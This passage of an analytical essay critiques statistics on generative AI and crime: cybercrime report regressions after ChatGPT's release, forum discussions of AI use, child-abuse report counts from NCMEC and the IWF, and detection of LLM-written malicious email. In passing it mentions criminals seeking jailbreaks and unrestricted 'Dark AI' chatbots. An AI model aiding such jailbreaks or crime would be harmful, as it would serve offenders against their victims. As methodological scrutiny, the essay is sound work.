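Both totals are correct, but only the 600 reports resulted from the first company's decision. That figure also depends on the rival's plans. If the rival hurried its model out in response to the first one, its model would otherwise have come later, and each extra month of delay adds 300 reports to the first company's share.

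## Cybercrime reports after the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) uses that day as the interruption date in two segmented regressions, one on weekly reports of malicious internet addresses and one on weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams. Both types of report jumped at that date.

The address data come from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) from which they have received attacks or spam. Administrators can connect their security software to the site. AbuseIPDB publishes only the latest 30 days, so Luu and Samuel rebuilt its history from copies in a public web archive. They obtained 464,190,074 reported addresses from 1 January 2022 to 29 October 2023. The scam data are 281,115 reports from Chainabuse, a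 website where cryptocurrency users report fraud, and cover 1 January 2021 to 10 October 2023.

| Weekly reports | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before and after the release | about 48 and 47 | about 100 and 45 |
| Starting level, b0 | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Earlier trend, b1 | +14,110 (p = 0.057) | +4.2 (p = 0.005) |
| Level change, b2 | +1,120,000 (p < 0.001) | +722 (p < 0.001) |
| Slope change, b3 | −16,670 (p = 0.079) | +10.2 (p = 0.044) |

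If the earlier trends had continued, AbuseIPDB would have received about 4.6 million reports in the week after the release, and Chainabuse would have received about 950. The jump was 24% of the projected level for AbuseIPDB and 76% for Chainabuse.

On AbuseIPDB, the estimated slope change of −16,670 reports a week adds up to a decline of about 780,000 after 47 weeks. This reduces the initial jump of 1.12 million to roughly 340,000, only 6% of the projected level. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because they compare the initial jump with a single week's change. The slope change is not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a lasting jump or one that had vanished by the autumn of 2023. On Chainabuse, the gap widens from 722 reports a week at the release to about 1,180 by October 2023.

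### The checks on the regressions

Luu and Samuel refitted both series with ARIMA models to allow for autocorrelation (ρ), which they estimated at 0.60 for AbuseIPDB and 0.65 for Chainabuse. With a ρ of 0.6, an average over 95 weeks is about as precise as one over 24 independent weeks.

The jump on AbuseIPDB stayed significant, with a 95% interval from 518,000 to 1.72 million. For Chainabuse, Luu and Samuel also controlled for the price of bitcoin, since a rising price could attract both scammers and victims. The estimated jump changed little, from 722 to 700, but its interval widened from 416–1,028 to 58–1,342. The slope change was no longer significant (p = 0.26). Luu and Samuel write that the findings remain significant after this check, but only the jump does. Their later discussion of sustained growth in crypto scams relies on the ordinary regression.

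The AbuseIPDB check has two discrepancies that should be explained before anyone relies on it. All four ARIMA coefficients match those from the ordinary regression to every printed digit, although estimating them together with the autocorrelation, as ARIMA does, normally changes them at least slightly. The printed interval for ρ, 0.522 to 0.796, is also not centred on the printed estimate of 0.603. The software may have stopped before it found the best fit, or the table may mix results from two runs.

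### More crime or more reporting?

Both outcomes count reports, so a change in reporting could produce the same jump as a rise in crime. For example, a hosting company that connects its servers to AbuseIPDB starts reporting attacks that it may have suffered for years. A few large automated reporters could plausibly account for the jump of 160,000 reports a day. The weekly counts also fluctuate much more after the release. Luu and Samuel interpret this as a change in malicious activity, but a few very large new reporters would have the same effect.

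They do not adjust for the number of reporters. It is not known whether that number grew suddenly in late 2022, but AbuseIPDB's records could show this. The obvious check, as in the Bangladesh study, is to count only reports from accounts active throughout.

The web archive is another possible source of error. Its software copies pages at irregular intervals, and if it missed AbuseIPDB for more than 30 days, some days would be permanently lost. Luu and Samuel do not say how many copies they found or how they handled missing days. The values on a least-squares line add up to the same total as the data, which allows a rough check. For AbuseIPDB, the two fitted lines add up to about 471 million over the whole period, close to the 464 million Luu and Samuel collected. So few entire weeks can be missing, though the check would not catch days they had filled in with estimates.

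For Chainabuse, the same sum of the fitted lines gives about 163,000 reports, but the dataset has 281,115. About 118,000 reports, or 42% of the total, seem to have dropped out between the collection and the regression. Undated or duplicate entries might account for the gap, but the article does not explain it. If the missing reports are unevenly spread over time, the jump could be larger or smaller than 722.

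The Chainabuse series starts in January 2021, at about 529 reports a week. But the site opened to the public with only "hundreds of reports", according to RTTNews' *TRM Labs Partners Crypto Industry to Launch Scam Reporting Platform*. More than 100 of these concerned crypto fundraising for Ukraine, which points to a launch after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The fitted line adds up to about 39,000 reports by then, so most of the early entries must have reached the site later, from another source.

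One candidate is Bitcoinabuse.com, a database of scammers' bitcoin addresses that a software engineer started in 2018. On 11 October 2023, the day after the Chainabuse series ends, TRM Labs (2023), the company behind Chainabuse, announced that it had bought the older site. It planned to merge all of that site's past reports into Chainabuse, according to crypto.news' *TRM Labs acquires Chainabuse* (the headline names the wrong site). If Luu and Samuel downloaded their data after the merger, the reports from before ChatGPT would come largely from Bitcoinabuse, and those from after it would come increasingly from a new site that was still gaining users. The regression would then compare two reporting systems. Luu and Samuel do not give the download date, so this is a conjecture, but anyone with the raw records could test it by separating the reports by origin.

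### Other events in late 2022

FTX, then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its customers had lost access to their money, and many other people had a new reason to distrust crypto businesses. Both effects could have increased reports on Chainabuse, as could fraudsters who offered to recover the lost funds.

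A segmented regression with one break can't separate the effect of the FTX collapse from that of ChatGPT's release three weeks later. If the collapse had caused the entire jump in reports on Chainabuse, the regression would still estimate a jump 88% as large at the ChatGPT date, because three high weeks at the end of a 100-week series barely change the earlier trend line. Adding the bitcoin price to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because it can account for people losing interest in crypto as the price fell, but not for reports from frightened customers or about fake recovery services. Daily counts would help more, since an analyst could check whether reports rose in the middle of November or at the end of the month.

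In mid-December 2022, US authorities announced the seizure of 48 websites selling distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it fails. The seizures can't explain the jump in reports on AbuseIPDB, because fewer attacks should mean fewer reports. They could have hidden part of a larger rise, or contributed to the later decline if their effects took time to appear. They may also have had little effect, if customers moved to other sellers within days. Because the seizures came only two weeks after the release, a weekly series has almost no data to separate the effects of the two.

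Neither regression includes a seasonal term. AbuseIPDB's data from before the release run from January to November 2022, so they contain no December. If attackers are usually busier around Christmas, or administrators slower to block them, the seasonal rise would look like an effect of ChatGPT. Chainabuse's data include one December from before the release, which is too few to establish a seasonal pattern.

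Luu and Samuel treat ChatGPT as the first commercial generative AI model, but OpenAI had sold access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, since 2020, and several image generators were public by the summer of 2022. Some of generative AI's effect on cybercrime may therefore already be in the trend before ChatGPT's release, so the regressions can at best estimate what that release added.

### An immediate jump

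A level change in the first week is hard to reconcile with gradual adoption, especially for AbuseIPDB. Much of the traffic that administrators report there comes from automated scanners and networks of hijacked machines, which their operators had built without ChatGPT. For reports to rise by a quarter at once, those operators would have had to start using ChatGPT within days. They could have done so only by typing into a web page, because OpenAI didn't offer programmers direct access to the ChatGPT model until March 2023. The estimated effect then shrinks over the following months, when adoption was presumably growing.

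The Chainabuse estimates are easier to reconcile with gradual adoption. If reports had risen steadily for six weeks and then levelled off at 1,000 extra a week, the regression would have estimated a jump of 716 and a slope change of about 9, close to the 722 and 10 that Luu and Samuel found. Six weeks is still fast, but a scammer who needs a persuasive message in better English could benefit from ChatGPT on the first day of using it.

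Luu and Samuel argue from two theories of how people use technology. In affordance theory, a tool's possible uses depend on both its capabilities and the user's aims. In technological amplification, tools magnify intentions people already have. On this account, a chatbot that writes text and code for anyone with a browser makes crime easier to commit, so crime should rise. They attribute the later decline on AbuseIPDB to greater public awareness and better defences.

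The theories don't predict when crime should rise or how the rise should develop. Luu and Samuel hypothesized only that the release would be associated with an overall increase in malicious activity. This let them use the same account to explain both a jump that faded and a jump that grew. Their hypothesis would have been easier to refute if it had specified the kinds of crime ChatGPT helps with and the expected delay.

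The strongest evidence for an effect of ChatGPT's release is that reports to both AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse jumped at that date. Different people report different offences to the two sites, so a change in one site's software or membership would not affect the other. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation for two large jumps at the same date. But the jumps could have separate causes. Chainabuse might have gained reports because of FTX's collapse or its own growth, and AbuseIPDB because a few big companies connected their servers.

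A placebo test on earlier dates, using only data from before the release, would show how unusual the jumps are. Chainabuse has about 100 earlier weeks of data, enough to test dozens of false dates. If jumps of several hundred reports appear at many of these dates, the one at the end of November 2022 is not unusual. A large jump at the site's own launch would show how strongly the count responds to reporting.

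AbuseIPDB has only 48 weeks of earlier data, too little for a convincing placebo test. Splitting them in the middle leaves 24 weeks on each side. By a rough calculation, if ρ is 0.6 and nothing happened, ordinary regression would still find a "significant" jump at the midpoint in about a quarter of such series. The size of the false jumps is therefore a better guide than their p-values. Luu and Samuel report no placebo test for either series. Even a perfect result would show only that something changed around 30 November, and the FTX collapse would remain a possible explanation for the change in Chainabuse reports.

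They write that a control series would help rule out alternative explanations, but they don't include one. AbuseIPDB asks reporters to state the type of attack, so different types could be compared within the site. Language models could plausibly have helped with phishing (messages or websites that trick people into giving up passwords) much sooner than with routine scanning for open connections. If both rose by a quarter in the same week, increased reporting would be the more likely cause, whereas a rise in phishing alone would make ChatGPT a much more likely explanation.

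Luu and Samuel write that "causality must be interpreted with caution", because observational data often omit some confounders. They also recommend interviewing security researchers and system administrators to find out how criminals use AI. They are less careful when they infer from the Chainabuse slope that generative AI affects different types of crime differently. On the article's evidence, reports to both sites rose around the end of 2022, and ChatGPT could have caused anywhere from none to most of the rise.

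### What criminals were discussing

If ChatGPT had quickly increased cybercrime, people who commit it might have discussed how they were using it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such discussions in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", found 808,526 threads, and kept the 97,895 started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

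Discarding the older threads left only one month of data before ChatGPT's release, so an interrupted time series is impossible with this sample. Hughes and colleagues used two methods to describe how criminals adopted AI. One was a topic model, software that groups similar texts, which they used to follow subjects over time. It produced 122 topics, of which they judged 11 to be about AI. To test the model, they checked six forum boards devoted to AI and found that it had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads there.

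The researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and used a language model to pick the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The language model's selection was misleading on its own because it consisted mostly of long conversations about coding. The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common.

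Discussion of some topics increased after model releases. In the months after ChatGPT came out, and around the launches of rival chatbots in 2023, users discussed the quality of chatbots' writing, automatic article production, ways of detecting AI text, and the future of search engines. Threads about reselling OpenAI credits and about "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safety restrictions) increased only a few months later. Discussion of coding assistants grew later still. Talk of AI and unemployment rose sharply around the releases of Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025. Volumes stayed low, however, and the AI topics never reached 100 threads in a month.

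The delay before the jailbreak threads appeared is some evidence against an immediate surge in cybercrime after ChatGPT's release. It isn't conclusive, because fraudsters don't need a jailbreak to get a polite email about an unpaid invoice.

Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI but limited success with it in the threads they read. Forum users asked for free access to "Dark AI" services, chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions, but rarely described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one such service admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Skilled programmers saved time on ordinary coding, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners got little from the tools, and most still relied on scripts written by others. After late 2024, many users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days.

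AI had caught on in businesses that already depended on automation and earned very little from each attempt. Users generated articles to earn advertising money from search engines, ran fake social media accounts and wrote to romance scam targets. Some also used it to produce logos and marketing text for dubious cryptocurrencies. But there was almost no discussion of using AI agents to run DDoS services or networks of hijacked machines. Hughes and colleagues' findings therefore make a real effect on Chainabuse more plausible than one on AbuseIPDB.

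Security companies described similarly slow uptake in the first two years, even though they have a commercial interest in alarming their customers. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* judged that criminals were adopting AI more slowly than legitimate industry. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet* found that many criminals were still only experimenting.

Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had begun to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Most used it for the general programming that any online business needs, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get good results. Many users announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money.

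Forum posts are a poor measure of how much crime takes place. NordLayer (2026), a network-security company, counted dark-web posts that mention the main AI tools and found that the number of posts rises by about 11% on average after a new model's release. Until 2026, the number always fell back within weeks. In February 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it rose by 44% and then stayed at about 2,500 a month for at least four months. The earlier rises look like temporary jumps and the 2026 rise like a lasting level change, but these are changes in discussion, which a new product can increase even if nobody commits an extra crime with it.

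Discussion can also decline while use grows. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, threads about automatic article writing peaked early and then became steadily rarer. They suspect that users shared methods at first and had less to discuss once the methods worked. An analyst who measured misuse by the number of threads would have reported that misuse fell.

Open forums also leave out many of the most capable offenders. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or larger criminal organisations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups among the attackers who had used Claude in the previous six months, and such groups have no reason to ask strangers for advice. Hughes and colleagues reply that a technique that worked would soon lead to a trade in tools, guides and services on the forums, as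 earlier ones did. This argument is reasonable for techniques that spread widely, but weaker for a group that makes more money by keeping its method secret.

Limited uptake does not rule out a real rise in reports. The forums give some idea of A(t), the share of offenders using a model, at least among those who post in public, but almost no information about d, the number of extra incidents each adopter causes. One spammer who automates a large operation can generate more reports than thousands of beginners who try a chatbot and give up.

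## Child-abuse reports labelled as generative AI

A change in reporting may plausibly have affected the AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse figures, but nobody has checked. For the American figures on child abuse and generative AI, the largest reporter has since explained what it was reporting, and its explanation accounts for most of the rise.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a US non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, a national service for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. Most reports come from technology companies, which must by law report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a rise of about 320-fold in two years. The *New York Times* had published a figure of 485,000 for the first half of 2025.

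### What the 1.5 million reports were

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides the 2025 reports by what the company had found.

| Reports in 2025 | What the company reported |
|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Suspected CSAM in Amazon's AI training data |
| over 12,000 | CSAM in other AI training data |
| over 7,000 | Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM |
| over 30,000 | Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM |
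| over 145,000 | Users altering or otherwise using a CSAM file with an AI tool, without a text prompt |
| over 3,000 | Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation |
| over 133,000 | Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what |

The training-data reports measure how much material companies scan before they build a model. No user has done anything with AI in these cases, and the images may be older than any image generator. The 30,000 reports of attempts measure what users asked for, whether or not they got it. The 145,000 reports concern existing illegal files that someone put into an AI tool. Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made material match what most people would understand by the label, and they make up about one in 200 of all the reports. If a new model had doubled that number, the total for 2025 would have risen by less than 0.5%.

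Amazon's reports contained nothing that police could act on. The company told Bloomberg that none of them concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI*, a reprint of Bloomberg's investigation. An automatic tool had compared the training data with a database of known images, and Amazon had deliberately set it to accept loose matches. Amazon's transparency report for 2025 put the number of these reports at 1,098,047. Its staff then reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. By Amazon's account, about 73% of the 1.5 million reports concerned images that were neither made with AI nor abusive.

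### How the figures were misread

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a single checkbox on the CyberTipline form, labelled "Generative AI". The technical documentation defines a tick as meaning that a file's content is believed to be AI-generated. But Pfefferkorn and her colleagues learned from interviews that companies also ticked the box for images in training data, text requests and known images that users had uploaded as part of a prompt.

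The *New York Times* published the half-year figure in July 2025 under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Of the 485,000 reports, 380,000 came from Amazon. News outlets repeated the story for six months, and a press release for a Senate bill cited it. Bloomberg published Amazon's explanation in January 2026, and Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the half-year's reports involved no AI-generated material. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the *Times* ran only a minor correction.

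NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail, but that companies would still decide how much to write. Amazon had not included the files in its reports. It replied, in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not be actionable.

Pfefferkorn's correction went somewhat too far. She concluded that there had never been a massive increase, partly because a senior NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". That is hard to reconcile with the 75,000 reports OpenAI made in the first half of 2025, unless the official meant only training data. The breakdown NCMEC published two months later supports her conclusion for images known to be AI-made, but not for misuse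 of AI tools more broadly. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made material, though about 80% of those are the reports of files put into a tool without a prompt. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made material in 2024 and 2025, so the misleading total does not mean that the harm is small.

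A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page leaves out Amazon's 1.1 million reports and revises the 2025 total to "more than 400,000". The number of unclear reports has grown from 133,000 to over 200,000, apparently because it now includes some 70,000 that the first breakdown had not assigned to any category. The total for 2024 is still 67,000. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn, and if NCMEC counted them as AI-related, the series now includes Amazon's reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Removing them from 2024 as well would raise the increase between the two years from sixfold to elevenfold.

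The revised figure has led to a new misleading headline. Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) states that reports of "AI-generated CSAM globally" rose 8,411%, which is the increase from 4,700 to 400,000. For half of the 400,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell what role AI had played. Childlight itself cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

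### Why no standard interrupted time series fits

The first image generators and ChatGPT were already public when NCMEC began tracking in January 2023, so there is no earlier trend to project.

Relabelling older files would not help much, because a count of AI-made images starts near zero and can only rise, whether the images add to the total or replace material that offenders would have obtained another way. A count of scams written with one particular model has the same problem.

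An analyst could instead choose a later release, such as a 2025 model, and use 2023 and 2024 as the earlier period, but NCMEC's public pages give only yearly and some half-yearly totals, about five points in all. The 2023 total is also not comparable with the later ones, because companies could not mark a file as AI-generated on the form until October 2023. The total for the first half of 2025 is uncertain too. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives 440,419 reports, about 45,000 fewer than the *Times* had published. That unexplained difference is more than six times the total for the first half of 2024 (6,835).

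A monthly series would still depend on a few companies. Amazon and OpenAI made about 94% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, so a decision by either company could change the total more than any change in offenders' behaviour. In 2026, Amazon changed its detection to produce far fewer false matches. The 2026 total will therefore probably be far below the original 1.5 million, and an analyst could mistakenly attribute the fall to a law or safeguard that took effect that year.

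Changes in the law can have a similar effect. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM, and raised the maximum fines for failing to report. Companies submitted 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes this twelvefold rise directly to the new duty, and it is difficult to think of another cause that would work so fast. The Act could also have increased the number of reports labelled as generative AI, although it did not create the label, since enticement may involve AI and higher fines give companies more reason to report doubtful cases.

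Growth in a company's business also raises its count. OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the same period of 2025, a 79-fold increase, according to TechStory. The number of pieces of content in those reports rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average report fell from more than three pieces to about one. The increase is therefore more than three times as large when measured in reports rather than content. OpenAI was also gaining users. If their number had grown fivefold, for example, reports per user would still have risen about sixteenfold, and better detection could account for an unknown part of that rise. OpenAI reports uploads as well as requests, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, so even its count does not measure generated images.

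### Series that could work

A usable series would follow one company and one act, with a constant definition. For instance, OpenAI could publish how many users it caught trying to generate CSAM each month, per million image requests, and the dates when it changed its detection. The release of its video app Sora in September 2025 could serve as an interruption date, with 20 months of earlier data if the series began in January 2024. The result would apply only to OpenAI, and offenders who moved there from another company's generator would look like new offenders.

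NCMEC could build a broader series from its staff's own labels. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had marked just over 11,000. Each month, staff could examine a random sample of the same size, drawn from companies that reported throughout the period, and apply the same criteria to old and new files. The sample should count each file once, since only 48% of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. This would estimate the share of material made with AI, and a company sending a million extra reports would not affect the estimate.

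The total number of reports comes closer to measuring volume, and it goes back to 1998, when the CyberTipline opened. Companies made more than 20 million reports in 2024 and about 21.2 million in 2025. Without Amazon's 1.1 million, the 2025 figure is about 20.1 million, so the total barely changed while the number labelled as AI grew many times over. But five companies make more than three-quarters of all reports, and 100,000 more reports of AI-made material would add only 0.5% to the total, so a flat total is weak evidence that AI added nothing.

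### Counts from the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that arranges the removal of child-abuse material, has its own analysts assess each suspected item, which avoids the ambiguous checkbox. But the IWF only began monitoring AI in early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), so its series has no earlier data either.

The IWF's figures for 2025 also depend heavily on the unit counted. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% rise in the number of AI-made images and videos. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many images. The Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* gives the IWF's count of videos alone. Subtracting that count from the total for images and videos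 gives the number of still images.

| IWF count of AI-made material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | about 265-fold |
| Still images, by subtraction | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | −35% |

The IWF's count of AI-made still images fell by about a third in 2025, a year the charity described as a record. It found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it now gives for all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The new count covers only still images (InternetUA, 2026, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми*), so the 40% rise is measured against an unusually low year. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be 2.8 times that of 2025 but only 1.8 times that of 2024.

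The fall in 2025 may be partly due to a change in measurement. Analysts used to identify many AI images by an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025. A more realistic image generator makes its output harder to recognise from the day of its release, so in an interrupted time series the error begins at the interruption date, and the count can fall while production rises. Offenders may also have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more time on it. To separate these explanations, the IWF could ask analysts to classify a mixed set of images of known origin every few months and use their success rate to adjust the count.

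The same analysts' count of all confirmed material could serve as a comparison series, because extra staff or better search tools would also raise it. They confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, about 7% more than in 2024. A general increase in the charity's work therefore cannot explain the 154% rise in AI reports, although a decision to look harder for AI material could.

Report Remove, a British service through which children can report sexual images of themselves, relies on children rather than analysts to recognise fakes, and a child can usually tell that a picture of them is false, however realistic it is. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software,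 and the number of reports also depends on how many children know of the service. Because Report Remove and the IWF's analysts find material in different ways, the rise in both counts makes a real increase in early 2026 more likely. Neither count shows which models offenders used.

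## Malicious email written with language models

NCMEC depends on companies to report whether AI was involved in a case, and they often can't tell. With email, researchers have the full text and can run the same detector on messages from before and after a release. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) does this with hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda Networks caught between February 2022 and April 2025. It estimates that by April 2025 attackers used language models to write at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain money. Both figures are shares, so they don't measure whether the amount of malicious email grew.

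### Calibrating a detector on old email

Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so researchers have no confirmed labels to check a detector against. Hao and colleagues used ChatGPT's release date instead. People almost certainly wrote all malicious email before then, so any earlier message that a detector flags is a false positive. The data include ten months from before the release, and the share of messages flagged in those months is the detector's false-positive rate.

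Old email can't be used to measure how many AI-written messages a detector misses, so Hao and colleagues also generated a varied set of emails with language models. Detectors of this kind typically score each message, and the analyst chooses the threshold above which a message counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the detector miss more AI-written text. All three detection methods that Hao and colleagues ran showed a steady increase after ChatGPT's release. The published figures come from the most precise method, whose flags are most likely to be right. They call the estimates conservative because this method misses some AI-written email.

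If p is the true share of AI-written email, s is the share of AI-written messages that the detector catches and f is its false-positive rate, then

flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 51% of spam and 14% of BEC. The true shares depend on its two error rates:

| False-positive rate, f | AI-written email caught, s | True AI share of spam | True AI share of BEC |
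|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 56% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 51% | 5% |
| 1% | 60% | 85% | 22% |

Ten times as many false positives would barely change the spam estimate but would cut the business email compromise (BEC) estimate by two-thirds. Missed AI text would make both estimates too low. The method therefore requires the false positive and false negative rates to stay roughly constant for 29 months after the release.

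False positives may have become more common because people's writing changed. A fraudster who imitates the polished style of recent business email could trigger a detector without using a language model, which would raise the estimate. Newer models may also write differently from those that produced the test emails. If the detectors recognise less of the newer models' output, the estimate is too low. Detectors of AI images have the same problem.

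Researchers can confidently update s but not f. To measure s, they can generate emails with each new model. To measure f, they need recent malicious emails that were certainly written by people, and the date of an email sent since November 2022 can't guarantee that. They could pay people to write scam emails under supervision, but those might not resemble real ones.

Email length could explain part of the gap between spam and BEC. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) notes that emails are often too short to give a detector much to analyse. A BEC attack may open with a single line asking whether the recipient is at their desk. If detectors miss more AI text in such messages, the true share of BEC attacks written with language models may be higher than 14%.

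### A sample of caught email

Hao and colleagues could study only the email that Barracuda detected. If better-written messages get past the filter more often, the sample contains too few of them and the estimate is too low. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that polished English had probably helped attackers evade spam filters.

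The size of this error depends on the filter. Teesside University reports that in a test of 63 phishing emails written with GPT-4, Yahoo blocked 90%, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. Suppose attackers send 5,000 AI-written and 5,000 human-written messages, and a filter blocks 14% of the AI-written ones, as Gmail did, and 95% of the human-written ones. The filter catches 700 AI-written messages and 4,750 human-written ones, so AI accounts for 13% of the caught email but half of what attackers sent.

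A filter can also make the AI share too high if it treats AI-style writing as suspicious. In the same test, Yahoo wrongly marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam. Barracuda wrote in May 2024 that signs of AI authorship could help a filter recognise malicious email, and that its researchers were building a detector. If Barracuda had added such a detector to its filter during the study, the AI share of caught email would have jumped that day even if attackers had not changed what they sent. Kaspersky, another security company, has since developed a detector for AI-written BEC, so the same problem could affect later studies of email that its products catch.

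An analyst could avoid most of this by sampling email before any filter removes it, such as at decoy addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence. Decoys attract bulk spam but little BEC, because BEC fraudsters usually target real employees. For BEC, Barracuda could instead run one version of its filter over stored email from the whole period, which would at least keep the selection rule the same.

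### The rise month by month

Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the AI share of spam rose steadily from November 2022 to early 2024, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. The AI share of business email compromise (BEC) emails was just above 10% during a brief spike in July 2023 and had reached only 14% by April 2025.

The share of spam written with language models roughly followed an S-shaped adoption curve. Spammers earn little from each message, so they had good reason to adopt a cheap writing tool early, yet the share took well over a year to approach half. This slow adoption makes it harder to believe that ChatGPT raised reports on AbuseIPDB by 24% within days of its release.

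The curve counts messages rather than senders, so the jump in March 2024 may mean that thousands of spammers adopted AI, or that a few big ones did. The levelling-off may mean that adoption stopped rising near half, or that it kept rising while the detectors missed more of the newer models' output. Grouping messages by campaign would help show how many spammers adopted AI, and testing the detectors on emails from each new model would help show whether they were missing more.

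Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers use models to produce many versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers try several wordings to see which works best. Rewording can inflate the measured share of AI-written email if the analyst discards identical copies. A human-written message sent 1,000 times then counts once, while 1,000 reworded versions of an AI-written message count 1,000 times.

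Attackers also use models to polish emails, so some of the 51% may be human drafts with corrected English. Flagged emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the rest, but that finding is partly circular because formal prose makes a detector more likely to flag an email. Barracuda also found that flagged emails conveyed no more urgency than the others, which is better evidence that attackers had improved their wording without changing their tactics.

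### The AI share and the amount of email

Suppose attackers sent a company's staff 10,000 spam messages a month before ChatGPT. An AI share of 51% is compatible with any of these later months:

| | Human-written | AI-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders switch tools | 4,900 | 5,100 | 10,000 |
| AI-written spam is all additional | 10,000 | 10,400 | 20,400 |
| Spam declines for another reason | 2,940 | 3,060 | 6,000 |

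Spam doubles in the second case and falls by 40% in the third, but the AI-written share is the same in all three. An interrupted time series of that share would find a large effect in each case. It would correctly show that senders had adopted AI, but an analyst who called this a rise in spam would be right only in the second case.

Harm can also change while volume stays the same. If one message in 1,000 deceives somebody, 10,000 messages produce 10 victims. If senders switch to AI for half of those messages, and AI-written messages succeed 1.5 times in 1,000, the same volume produces between 12 and 13 victims. There is some evidence that AI-written messages can be more persuasive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an evaluation in which more than 30% of recipients clicked on links in AI-written spear phishing (phishing tailored to its target), a higher rate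 than for human-written messages. That result may not apply to bulk spam.

### Phishing counts after November 2022

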